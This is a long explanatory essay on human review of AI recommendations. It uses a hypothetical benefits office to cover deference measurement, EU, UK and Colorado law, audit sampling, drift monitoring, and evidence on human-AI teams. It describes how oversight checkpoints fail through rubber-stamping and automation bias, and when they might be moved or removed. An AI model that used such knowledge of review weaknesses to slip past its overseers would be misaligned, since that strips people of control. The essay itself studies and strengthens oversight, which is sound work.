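An office should not use a coin flip to decide what the AI recommends on a real benefits claim. If its reviewers had a deference effect of 72 points, changing the recommendation on 100 valid claims from award to refusal would lead them to refuse support to about 72 families. The more reviewers defer, the more harm the experiment does. Random variation is acceptable in live work only when both options are equally good for the people affected, someone can easily reverse the result, and the reviewers have agreed to take part.

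Withholding advice can be ethical if nobody knows whether it improves decisions and reviewers can do the work competently without it. The Dane County trial largely met these conditions, because judges already made bail decisions without the scores. A hospital shouldn't hide the output of a tool known to catch brain bleeds that doctors miss, or suppress a warning about a dangerous drug combination. Even a justified trial needs a rule for stopping early if one group clearly does worse.

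The benefits office can vary recommendations safely on closed claims. It could pick 40 claims where experienced caseworkers think either decision is defensible and give all 40 to each of its five reviewers. Each time a reviewer gets a claim, a coin flip would decide what the AI appears to recommend. If the reviewers agreed with the recommendation in 140 of the 200 decisions, or 70%, the deference effect would be 40 points (twice 70, minus 100). Its margin of error would be about 13 points, because doubling the agreement rate also doubles its margin.

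Reviewers should know beforehand that the exercise includes altered recommendations, and be told afterwards which ones. The warning may make them more sceptical than usual, so the result could understate how much they defer to the AI in their normal work. The exercise should not trigger any payments or letters.

On live claims, the office can use blind second reviews or have reviewers record an answer before they see the AI's. In both cases, someone still considers the AI's advice before the decision takes effect. When the office introduces a new AI system, it could start with a random half of its teams and give the system to the others a few months later. The teams still waiting would serve as a comparison group, and no team would be permanently denied a useful tool.

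Some comparisons require no experiment. If the screen marks a claim as high risk at a score of 60, the office can compare decisions on claims scoring just below and just above 60, much as the study of veterinary radiologists did. A past fault, like the one that gave Allegheny County's hotline workers wrong scores, can also provide a comparison. An outage that hides the AI's recommendations for a day is useful only if that day's claims are typical. If the system tends to fail on Mondays, when the office receives its most complicated claims, the comparison would mix the effect of losing the AI with the effect of harder claims.

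## Showing an outsider that the review was real

The benefits office now has estimates of how many errors its reviewers catch and how much they defer to the AI. A claimant who is refused has only the letter's statement that a member of staff made the decision. If the claimant complains to a regulator or goes to court, the office will have to prove that statement.

What an organisation has to prove about its review depends on which law applies. The EU's AI Act requires human oversight in its own right. Under European and British data protection law, and new rules in California and Colorado, a decision with enough human involvement falls outside some or all of the rules on automated decisions, so an organisation has an incentive to claim that a person was involved.

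### The EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU AI Act applies to high-risk AI systems, which include many used in hiring, credit scoring and public benefits. The provider, the company that develops the system, must design it so that people can oversee it effectively. Reviewers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. The article also names automation bias and requires the provider to enable reviewers to "remain aware" of it.

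Article 26 requires the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The deployer must also keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months. A dispute over a refusal can last much longer, so the benefits office would be wise to keep its review records until the time for appeals has passed.

These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU postponed them. McClune (2026), in *AI’s human in the loop means you*, gives December 2027 as the deadline for most global companies and complains that nobody explains how to meet it. For AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, the deadline is August 2028.

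An inspector can check training records fairly easily, but the duty on automation bias is harder to enforce. The legal scholars Johann Laux and Hannah Ruschemeier point out that the duty falls on the provider, although some causes of the bias lie in the deployer's workplace. It is also hard to prove that automation bias produced a particular decision. Awareness alone did not protect the physicians in the Qazi trial from the bias.

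### Decisions with no real human involvement

Since 2018, Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, has given people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if that decision has legal or similarly significant effects. It exempts decisions that a contract makes necessary, a law authorises or the person has explicitly agreed to. Europe's data protection authorities warn in their guidelines that an organisation can't escape the article by fabricating human involvement. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data.

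The test applies to each decision separately. Of the benefits office's 1,000 weekly recommendations, 625 take effect without a real check. Those 625 decisions are automated even if reviewers detect a high share of the errors in the other 375, so the office needs a legal ground for any refusals among them.

In December 2023, the Court of Justice of the European Union extended Article 22 to some scores that feed into a human decision. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had given a bank a loan applicant's score, and the bank refused the loan. SCHUFA argued that only the bank had made a decision. The Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led to refusal in almost all cases. The Court reasoned that applicants would otherwise lack protection, because the bank could not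 explain the score and the agency would not have to.

The Court gave no percentage at which a lender starts to draw strongly on a score. It relied on how often refusals follow low scores. That measures agreement, which, as with the 200 illness claims, can't distinguish independent reviewers from deferential ones. A benefits office that buys its recommendations from a vendor and follows 95% of them would therefore want evidence of what its reviewers decide without seeing the recommendation.

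Under Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision is based solely on automated processing if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone judging whether involvement was meaningful must consider, among other things, how far the decision relied on profiling. Ministers can add detail through regulations. The ICO confirms that the Act's data protection provisions are now in force.

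The Act allows more automated decisions than the EU does, as long as people can learn about the decision, respond to it, contest it and obtain human intervention. But it keeps tight limits on significant automated decisions that use sensitive data, including health data. A decision on an illness claim in a British benefits office would usually fall under those limits if the human review were only a formality.

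According to the ICO's general guidance on AI, decisions may count as solely automated if reviewers routinely agree with the system and can't show that they genuinely assessed its output. This could happen even to an organisation with careful reviewers if it kept no evidence of their assessments.

### A "purely symbolic act"

Uber deactivated several drivers' accounts for suspected fraud, and the drivers argued that software had in effect dismissed them. Uber replied that specialist staff had investigated. A lower court accepted this in 2021, but in April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found that Uber had not shown that the human involvement was more than a "purely symbolic act". Among other things, Uber had not established what qualifications and knowledge the staff had.

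Uber's staff may have read every file, and the court didn't find otherwise, but the company had too little evidence to prove it. In related judgments the same day, the court ordered Uber and another ride-hailing company, Ola, to give drivers more information about automated decisions that affected them.

Even genuine human review can leave other legal duties unmet. In 2020, the Court of Appeal of England and Wales considered police use of live facial recognition in South Wales. The police pointed out that officers stopped someone only if two people, including a police officer, had decided to act on a match. The court held that this safeguard did not satisfy the force's duty to find out whether the software was biased by race or sex. It noted that people also make mistakes, particularly when identifying others.

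### Colorado's presumption

Colorado has gone further than these laws in specifying what counts as proof. Its legislature passed SB 26-189 in May 2026 to replace an earlier AI law that never took effect. The new law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking* page. It covers decisions about jobs, housing, loans, education, insurance, healthcare and public benefits.

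The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* applies to technology that an organisation uses to "materially influence" such a decision, which means that the output must be more than a trivial factor and must affect the outcome. The law exempts tools that people use solely to summarise, organise or present information for human review. The benefits office's AI might qualify for this exemption if it only extracted payments from bank statements, but it would not if it recommended refusal.

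The Attorney General adopted detailed rules on 19 November. Under the text quoted in *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof* (Staney, 2026), an output is "presumed to Materially Influence" a decision if it is a rank, score, classification or recommendation about a person and the deployer reviewed it "before or during the decision-making process". For example, if a recruiter saw a candidate's score before making a decision, the state presumes that the score materially influenced it.

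The employer can rebut the presumption with evidence that the person who decided:

- independently reviewed or analysed "substantial information" other than the AI's output
- had the time reasonably necessary to do so
- had the authority to carry out their own review
- had enough expertise in the subject.

Evidence that the employer made a decision inconsistent with the output also counts.

In one example from the rules, a hiring manager reads work samples, interviews every candidate and sees each one's AI score. The presumption applies because the manager saw the score, but the employer can probably rebut it with evidence of the review. The employer can't rebut it if the manager picks whoever the AI ranked first without reviewing anything else.

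This wording followed months of argument. In August, the Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) invited comments on what "materially influence" should mean, and the department's draft rules offered two standards. The department chose the second, which Byte Back (2026), a privacy law blog, had thought organisations would find easier to satisfy with their current workflows.

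An October draft rule presumed that an AI output had influenced a decision if the decision-maker had reviewed the output and it was "consistent with the outcome". Crenshaw (2026) objected on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*. Crenshaw argued that the rule "penalizes accuracy rather than measuring it", because the presumption would apply even when a trained reviewer reached the AI's conclusion on independent grounds. Crenshaw also argued that the rule would weaken the incentive to use human review at all.

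Crenshaw is right that agreement doesn't prove influence. But a presumption only settles who has to produce the evidence, and the employer has the records. In the adopted passages that Staney quotes, the presumption depends on whether the decision-maker saw the score. This test avoids treating agreement as guilt, although it covers more decisions.

The more serious weakness is that the rebuttal evidence concerns the conditions of the review and does little to show whether the score changed the result. The analysts in Anthropic's trial had expertise, source material and the authority to choose, yet their choices showed a deference effect of 72 points. An employer with staff like them could plausibly rebut the presumption even though the AI had shaped most of the decisions. Decisions made with the score hidden would be better evidence of its influence.

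An employer could perhaps avoid the presumption by having the manager make a final decision before seeing the score. This would not work if the score had already determined which candidates reached the manager, or if the manager could change the decision after seeing the score.

If the employer can't rebut the presumption, the rest of the law applies, and the employer must give a rejected candidate an explanation within 30 days. The August draft of the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026) required this explanation to describe the role of any human reviewers as well as the AI's. One sample disclosure stated that the AI's score had carried the same weight as the interviewers' scores. An employer that makes such a claim needs records to support it.

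The candidate can also ask for a person to review the decision. Staney reports that the employer must confirm the request within 10 days and finish the review within 45, and that AI "may not assist". The reviewer needs training and the authority to override the original decision.

Employers may not face penalties straight away. Staney wrote on 3 December that the rules had been adopted but were not yet final, and that a court order had paused enforcement. The order, issued in the AI company xAI's challenge to the law, lasts until two weeks after the judge rules. Only the Attorney General can enforce the law, and organisations have 60 days to correct a violation. The presumption determines only whether the law covers a tool, not whether anyone discriminated.

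California's rules on automated decisions start on the same day but apply only when a business uses an output to make a significant decision without human involvement. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) sets out the three conditions for involvement: the reviewer must know how to interpret and use the output, analyse it along with any other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. If a company operates in both states, the same recruiter's review could take a tool outside California's rules but leave it within Colorado's until the company produces its evidence.

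### The evidence file

Staney, who has worked in recruitment for 20 years, writes that teams tracked how fast recruiters decided but never recorded how they reached their decisions. An organisation with only that record can't reconstruct the evidence after a complaint. A file for the benefits office might contain the items below, several of which come from the ICO's audit checklist.

| Item | Claim it supports | How an auditor could test it |
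|---|---|---|
| Description of the review point, with the rules for choosing cases | A person could stop the decision before it took effect | Reject a test case and see whether a letter or payment still goes out |
| Job descriptions and reporting lines | Reviewers had authority and independence | Find overrides that a manager reversed, and ask who signed and why |
| Qualifications and training records | Reviewers were competent | Look for decisions that reviewers made before their training |
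| Staff hours and caseloads | Reviewers had enough time | Divide hours by cases, then time an experienced caseworker on a few of them |
| Saved review screens and source documents | Reviewers had information besides the AI's output | Open the saved version and try to reach a decision from it |
| Decision log, with reasons for approvals and overrides | A person examined this case | Compare entries with records from other systems |
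| Planted-error results and blind reviews | Reviewers could detect errors and did not simply defer | Check how the office built the tests and whether it left any results out |
| Requests for human review, with replies | Claimants could contest decisions | Follow several requests from arrival to outcome |
| Minutes and records of changes | Managers acted on poor results | Pick a bad result and trace what happened next |

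The first four items show that real review was possible. A court will usually want evidence about a particular claim, which the saved screen and the log provide. Planted errors and blind reviews show how reviewers perform overall, but they can't prove that anyone read a particular claimant's bank statement.

Contestability's *Making review rights usable*, a comment that Kerry Thornhill filed in Colorado's rulemaking, calls for records of what reviewers actually considered. Thornhill argues that people also need to know the grounds of a decision before they can challenge it. The same record could both document the review and supply those grounds. If a claim is refused because of a £600 payment, and both the review log and the decision letter identify that payment, the claimant can point out that the money came from savings.

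If a contractor supplies the reviewers, the ICO expects the organisation to check that they review at the right stage and as directed. It also expects a way to review decisions again if a reviewer proves unreliable. The benefits office would need to be able to find every claim decided by that reviewer.

### Testing a sample of decisions

An auditor who looks only at overrides will miss rubber-stamping, which shows up in the approvals. Over 13 weeks, the benefits office's reviewers check 4,875 claims, override the AI on about 430 and approve about 4,450. A random sample of 100 would contain only about nine overrides, so it is better to sample each group separately, for example 60 approvals and 40 overrides. The auditor should choose the files, because the office may be tempted to offer its best ones.

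For each approval, the auditor checks that the reviewer opened the source documents before deciding and spent enough time to read them. The auditor can use the document store's access records for this, because the review team can't edit them. The auditor then compares the reviewer's reason with what was on the screen. Citing a fact missing from the AI's summary is good evidence of independent reading, but repeating the summary is inconclusive, since a careful reviewer may have agreed with it. For a few approvals, the auditor can ask an outside caseworker to decide the claim without seeing the AI's recommendation.

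For each override, the auditor checks that the new decision took effect and that nobody quietly reversed it. Some overrides may have changed only the wording. The auditor also checks the dates, because a burst of overrides just before an announced audit suggests that someone wanted to improve the figures.

Suppose nobody opened a source document in 12 of the 60 sampled approvals. That is 20%, with a plausible range of about 12% to 32%, or between 530 and 1,400 such approvals over the 13 weeks. If the same is true of two of the 40 sampled overrides, the overall failure rate is about 19% when each group is weighted by its size. The auditor can't report the unweighted rate of 14 in 100, because approvals are far more common in the office than in the sample.

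Even if all 60 approvals pass, the true failure rate could be as high as 5%, which would be more than 200 claims. To lower that upper limit to 1%, the auditor would have to examine about 300 approvals and find no failures.

The auditor should also interview reviewers. If a reviewer doesn't know how to override the AI, or has never heard of a colleague doing so, that casts doubt on the review even when the file is well organised. Asking about a recent disagreement with a manager can reveal pressure that isn't in the documents.

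### Green's objection

Ben Green, a scholar of technology policy, argued in 2022 that rules on human oversight can do harm even when organisations follow them. Green examined 41 policies that required people to oversee government algorithms. The policies assumed that people could catch an algorithm's mistakes, but research suggested that they mostly could not. Green concluded that oversight gives a false sense of security and makes it easier for governments to adopt flawed or controversial systems. According to Green, oversight also shifts responsibility from the agencies and vendors who chose the system to the front-line staff who operate it.

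In 2016, the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed a judge to consult a proprietary risk score at sentencing, even though the defendant could not examine how the software weighed the factors. The court allowed this partly because the judge still had discretion over the sentence.

Green would require an agency to first justify using an algorithm at all and provide evidence that its planned oversight works. The public could then review the agency's proposal, which could not go ahead without approval. Green doesn't propose removing people from decisions.

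Critics can reply that the evidence on reviewers is more mixed than Green's argument implies. Allegheny County's hotline workers, for example, resisted many faulty scores. Crootof and colleagues' point that people in the loop do more than correct errors also applies here. In a separate paper, Laux proposes designing oversight around distrust of the overseers, for example through collective decisions and limited terms of office.

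One reply is that the law rarely relies on oversight rules alone. The AI Act also requires high-risk systems to meet standards for accuracy, data quality and risk management, and the English court refused to let a human check replace a test for bias. Without a right to human review, a claimant with an unusual case might also have nobody to explain it to while the agency improves the system.

These replies are strongest where oversight is one duty among several. They answer Green less well where human involvement can remove other protections, as under Article 22 and California's rules, because even a weak review can then benefit the organisation. Colorado makes it harder to benefit from a weak review by putting the burden of proof on the deployer, but its list of evidence doesn't require anyone to show that reviewers catch errors. A regulator that asked for detection rates and blind reviews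 before a system went live would come much closer to what Green wants, but it would also delay some systems that would have helped people.

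## Deciding whether to repair, move or remove a review point

A review point can be fully documented and still make an office's decisions worse. When a review point performs poorly, managers can repair it, move it to other cases or another stage, or remove it. A low detection rate isn't enough to choose between these options, because it can result from rushed reviewers or from case files that lack the information reviewers need.

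### Reading the measures together

| Pattern | Likely causes | Check that separates them | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few errors caught, short reviews | Too many cases; a habit of approving | Give the same reviewers a similar batch with ample time | If they use the time and catch more, cut the workload. If they still rush, give feedback and fewer, riskier cases |
| Few errors caught, long reviews | Missing evidence; checks that can't expose the fault | Give the missed cases to an experienced colleague with the same file | If the colleague finds the errors, train reviewers. If not, add evidence or a call to the claimant |
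| Many planted errors caught, almost no live overrides | The AI is rarely wrong; the tests are too easy; real overrides cost reviewers something | Recheck approved live cases blind | If errors are rare, review fewer cases. If not, build harder tests and remove the penalty |
| Many overrides, low precision | Distrust of the AI; a misread rule; outside pressure | Recheck overrides by reason, reviewer and type of claimant | Show the AI's track record, clarify the rule or deal with the pressure |

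Suppose the benefits reviewers catch 45 of 50 planted errors but override only four of every 1,000 live recommendations. If they caught real errors equally well, the AI would be making only four or five errors per 1,000 recommendations, and the office could reasonably stop reviewing most claims. To check whether they do, the office asks experienced caseworkers to decide 300 approved claims without seeing the AI's recommendations, which takes 100 hours.

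If they find no errors, the error rate among approvals is probably below 1%. If they find nine, the reviewers are missing about 30 errors in every 1,000 recommendations and catching at most 12% of the real errors. The office would then use harder tests and ask reviewers what happens when they override a real claim.

The 36 people overseeing a coding agent ran the wrong checks. Extra time doesn't help with that, so they probably needed training more than a lighter workload.

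Imprecise overrides may have little to do with skill. *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (Esthappan, 2025) draws on interviews with judges in four large US criminal courts and found that they used risk scores strategically to manage competing institutional pressures. Training judges to interpret the scores wouldn't change those pressures. Overall rates can also hide unequal treatment. The Intercept (2020) reports research showing that Kentucky judges were more likely to override a moderate risk score and set cash bail when the defendant was Black.

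### Watching for drift

Reviewers who do well this quarter may do worse next year. A *control chart*, a tool from factory quality control, helps an office tell a real change from ordinary variation. The office plots a rate every week, along with its average from a stable period and a limit on each side. For an average rate p based on n cases a week, the usual limits are

p ± 3√(p(1 − p)/n).

The benefits reviewers check 375 claims a week and override about 9% of them, so the limits for the weekly override rate are 4.6% and 13.4%. A week with fewer than 18 overrides or more than 50 is worth investigating. If nothing has changed, such a week should occur about once in seven years.

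These limits are slow to pick up a small change. If the override rate fell to 7% and stayed there, the office would wait six or seven months, on average, for a week below the lower limit. A common extra rule is to investigate when the weekly rate has been on the same side of the average for eight weeks in a row. This would pick up the fall to 7% in about 11 weeks, but the two rules together would raise a false alarm about once every three years.

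The office can also chart the detection rate for planted errors, but with 50 tests a quarter and an average of 80%, the limits are 63% and 97%, so only a large drop would stand out. The office should recalculate the limits for the override rate whenever it changes the AI or the way it chooses claims, since a lower rate may just mean there are fewer errors to correct.

Reviewers can come to rely on a tool less over time, as well as more. In 2011, Kentucky made risk assessment a mandatory part of bail decisions. Stevenson's *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018), which covers more than a million criminal cases, found that judges changed how they set bail but later returned towards their earlier habits. Pretrial release rose only slightly, and missed court dates and pretrial crime also rose. An evaluation after a few months would have overstated the law's lasting effect.

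Programmers who review AI-written code seem to have approved more of it over time. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed AI agents' code in open-source projects between January and July 2025. These reviewers approved 27.9% of submissions in the earliest tenth of their reviews and 42.4% in the latest tenth. Their comments on specific lines fell from 1.01 to 0.79 per review. In the same projects, the approval rate for human-written code fell from 37.8% in January to 29.1% in June.

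Yu and colleagues think habit explains this better than well-founded trust, because the reviewers who became more approving also commented less. But better code would also lead to more approvals and fewer comments, and the researchers didn't measure code quality directly. Rechecking a random sample of early and late approvals could show which explanation is right.

They recommend rotating reviewers, showing them their own approval trends alongside defects found later, and auditing long runs of approvals. An office has to choose carefully how long a run triggers an audit, because at a 9% override rate, a benefits reviewer who checks 75 claims a week will approve 30 in a row by chance every two or three weeks.

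Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Beyond Lexical Metrics*, analysed the same reviews and found that approval rose gradually, which is a good reason to use the eight-week rule. The vocabulary and technical detail of reviewers' comments showed no steady decline. Changes in approval also tended to come before changes in technical detail, so monitoring reviewers' written reasons may not give an office early warning.

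### When the AI improves

Suppose a new model cuts the benefits office's errors from 50 to 5 per 1,000 claims. The original reviewer, who spends six minutes on each claim, still catches 80% of errors and wrongly overrides about 1.05% of correct recommendations. Per 1,000 claims, review now catches 4 errors and introduces about 10, leaving about 11 errors, compared with 5 without review.

For review to reduce errors again, the false override rate f has to satisfy

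995f < 4, or f < 0.4%.

The reviewer can wrongly override at most about one in 250 correct recommendations, compared with one in 95 now. Requiring stronger evidence before an override would lower the rate, but the reviewer would also catch fewer errors. In this table, the reviewer's d′ stays at about 3.1.

| Detection rate | False override rate | Errors caught | Errors introduced | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
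| 80% | 1.05% | 4.0 | 10.5 | 11.5 |
| 70% | 0.43% | 3.5 | 4.3 | 5.8 |
| 60% | 0.19% | 3.0 | 1.9 | 3.9 |
| 50% | 0.08% | 2.5 | 0.8 | 3.3 |

Even in the last row, the reviewer removes one error for every 59 hours of reviewing, compared with one every 3 hours and 20 minutes when the AI made 50 errors.

The office could instead keep the reviewer's current threshold and have a second person confirm each of the 14 or 15 weekly overrides. If that person judged 90% of them correctly, about 2.5 errors would remain. The second person should also check some approvals.

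Moving the review point would take much less time. Suppose three of the five errors are in 100 claims where the AI could not read a document. Reviewing only those claims would take ten hours, catch 2.4 errors and introduce one, leaving 3.6 errors.

This assumes the reviewer is equally careful with the better model, which may be optimistic. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) describes a 2022 experiment by Dell'Acqua in which recruiters with higher-quality AI evaluated CVs less carefully and did worse than recruiters with deliberately imperfect AI. The office therefore needs to measure both rates again after a major update.

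### People with AI compared with AI alone

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. About 85% of the results came from tasks with a fixed set of options, such as classifying images or spotting fake hotel reviews, and most of the AI systems were not generative. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, much as a reviewer does at a review point.

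On average, people working with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than the better of the two working alone. When the AI alone was better than people alone, adding a person lowered its performance by 0.54. When people were better, the combination outperformed people alone by 0.46.

One set of experiments used the same interface for several tasks, with an AI that was right 73% of the time. On fake hotel reviews, people alone scored 55% and people with the AI scored 69%, which was worse than the AI alone. On bird photographs, people alone scored 81% and people with the AI scored 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know better when to trust the AI.

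The results varied widely between experiments. *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that the studies from 2022 and 2023, taken by themselves, showed no overall gain or loss.

The same researchers have since examined generative AI in *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), using AI agents to find studies and extract their results. The October 2026 version covers 420 papers on making decisions and creating content. People again did better with AI than alone, by 0.53 standard deviations. In the 171 results that included a test of the AI alone, people working with AI did 0.35 standard deviations worse than whichever did better alone, the person or the AI. Splitting a task between the person and the AI was associated with better results, though that analysis was exploratory.

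Medicine shows a similar pattern. A 2025 review by Liu and colleagues pooled 52 studies of clinicians working with AI. According to *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment*, AI generally improved clinicians' performance, but clinician-AI teams outperformed both the clinician alone and the AI alone less often than expected. Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) quotes the review's finding that teams did not outperform the AI alone. *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) calls the evidence on language models specifically preliminary and highly uncertain.

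*Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?* (Emanuel, Baker-Butler and colleagues, 2026), a JAMA essay, argues that once AI is consistently better than physicians, having physicians correct it will probably make care worse. The essay covers taking a history, diagnosing, choosing tests, prescribing according to guidelines and managing chronic disease. Its evidence comes mainly from language models such as GPT-4, OpenAI's o3 and Google's AMIE. In one comparison, o3 ranked the right diagnosis first in 60% of 377 complex cases, while 20 internal medicine physicians did so in 15.9% of a subset of those cases.

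Nearly all of this evidence comes from written or simulated cases, according to Epocrates' *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (2026). The essay makes an exception for radiology, where AI alone has not reliably beaten physicians. One of its authors runs an AI clinic company, and another has invested in that company and in OpenAI. But newer models have replaced those in the studies, so the results may understate what AI can do now.

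Evidence that an AI outperforms physicians isn't enough to show that a physician's review would do harm. A physician who would misdiagnose many cases alone can still reduce errors by overriding the AI only rarely and usually being right when they do. To infer harm from the AI's better performance, the essay relies on pooled results such as the 2024 meta-analysis, which mostly covered a different kind of AI system. The newer analysis of generative AI makes the inference more plausible, but it can't show what would happen in a particular clinic.

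Ranji objects in *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD* that better diagnosis scores may not make patients healthier. In a randomised trial in Kenyan clinics, a language-model tool improved the documentation of diagnoses and treatment plans but did not reduce treatment failure. The trial tested clinicians using AI, so its results are a reason to choose measures carefully but don't show how AI performs alone.

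Feedback might repair some of these losses. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, reanalysed the 2024 meta-analysis and found that only 10 of its 74 papers included conditions where participants learned the right answers. People who had AI explanations but no feedback did worse than the better of the human or the AI alone, by 0.31. With both explanations and feedback, they did better by 0.30, although the range of plausible values included zero. No study had varied feedback experimentally. Still, benefits reviewers get little feedback, and giving them more is an inexpensive step to try before removing them.

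People may also contribute more when they revise a text than when they approve a decision. In *Physician-revised AI-generated drafts are associated with higher ratings of written explanations*, a small study of written explanations for end-of-life care, health professionals rated their medical validity. An estimated 85% of scores were 4 or higher for AI drafts that physicians had revised, compared with 65% for physicians' own texts and 53% for unrevised AI drafts.

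### Reasons to keep a reviewer anyway

Review can be worthwhile even if it increases the number of errors. Suppose one of the AI's five errors would make a family lose its home, which does 50 times the harm of an ordinary error. If an ordinary error counts as one unit of harm, review with an 80% detection rate prevents about 43 units and causes about 10. If only a few kinds of refusal can do such damage, the office can review only those and still get most of the benefit.

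This depends on reviewers catching the severe error. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that automation leaves people least prepared for rare events that demand skill and familiarity, which is when oversight matters most. The office should plant some severe errors to test whether reviewers catch them.

New conditions are another reason to keep people involved. The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* summarises an article by W. Nicholson Price II, who co-wrote *Humans in the Loop*. Price describes a pneumonia algorithm that worked in the hospital where it was developed but failed in others because it had learned features of that hospital's surroundings. A local radiologist might notice such a failure, but few of the physicians in the heart-sound experiment noticed the failure they faced. *Confirmation bias* cites a 2021 study of three tasks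 in which people with AI did no better than the AI alone on unfamiliar kinds of examples. A temporary review after a change in the rules, the model or the claimants seems sensible, provided the office also rechecks a random sample.

Someone has to be responsible for the decisions, but that person doesn't have to sign each one. Toro-Tobon and colleagues argue that putting a clinician in the loop shifts responsibility for safety from developers to doctors. If the benefits office stops reviewing renewals, it can name the manager who made that choice and hold them responsible for the error rate.

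The claim to be heard by a person is harder to meet by other means. John Whyte, head of the American Medical Association, told Axios that "physicians have to be in the loop" because health care is delivered to people (*Doctors argue their role in the age of AI*, 2026). But a reviewer who only reads a file and never speaks to the claimant doesn't give them a hearing either. The office could spend some of its review hours calling people before it refuses them, while still meeting any legal duty to keep a reviewer.

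### Alternatives to checking every case

| Method | What it does well | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Review before each decision | Can stop an error before it does harm | Some errors get through, and reviewers add their own |
| Random sample | Estimates the error rate and can expose new faults | Errors outside the sample stay uncorrected |
| Appeals | Correct individual cases and give claimants a hearing | Wrongful awards, and people who don't appeal |
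| System-level monitoring | Finds faults that affect many cases or one group | One-off errors |
| Automated check of each case | Can block errors at any volume | Mistakes that the checker shares with the AI |

If the benefits office's AI makes 5 errors in 1,000 claims, a random sample of 50 claims a week will contain about 13 errors a year. Checking the sample corrects almost none of the AI's errors, but it can show when the AI gets worse. At the usual error rate, checkers would find two or more errors in a week's sample about once every nine months. If the AI returned to 50 errors in 1,000, they would do so in 72% of weeks, assuming they find every error in the sample.

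Price wants hospitals to give clinicians limited, well-defined oversight roles, and wants regulators to test medical AI with little clinician oversight. Experts would then audit random samples of its output. Axios reports that Alon Bergman, Robert Wachter and Ezekiel Emanuel propose licensing autonomous clinical AI in a similar way to doctors. Both proposals shift work from individual clinicians to institutions. Price acknowledges that smaller hospitals often lack the staff and expertise to test AI locally, so they may need outside help.

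A less drastic option is to divide the cases between the AI and the reviewers. The *Third annual transplant AI symposium* describes a study of 227 radiologists reading chest X-rays, in which the AI outperformed 78% of them on a standard measure of accuracy. Showing radiologists the AI's output did not improve their performance on average, because they gave it too little weight. Pranav Rajpurkar, whose team ran the study, suggests letting the AI read the cases where it is confident and leaving the rest to clinicians, who would get AI help only when they are unsure. The random sample would still have to include the cases the AI reads.

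Changing the AI can also reduce the need for review. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* describes two systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same reliability target, people had to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's.

Claude Code now replaces one review point, manual approval, with an automated classifier by default. When Anthropic made this change, it reported that team and enterprise customers who used the classifier completed about 25% more code changes. Those customers had chosen to adopt it, so they may have differed from other customers. According to Hyrax, enterprise customers still have to switch it on themselves, so an organisation can test it on its own work before giving up manual approval.

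The benefits office could make a similar change in stages, starting with a type of claim where errors are rare and easy to reverse, such as unchanged renewals. It would remove prior review from a random half of these claims, then blindly recheck both halves after three months to see whether the reviewed claims contained fewer errors. Before extending the change, the office should write down what would lead it to restore review, such as two errors in one week's random sample. It also has to keep enough caseworkers in practice at deciding claims without the AI so that they can take over if that point is reached.
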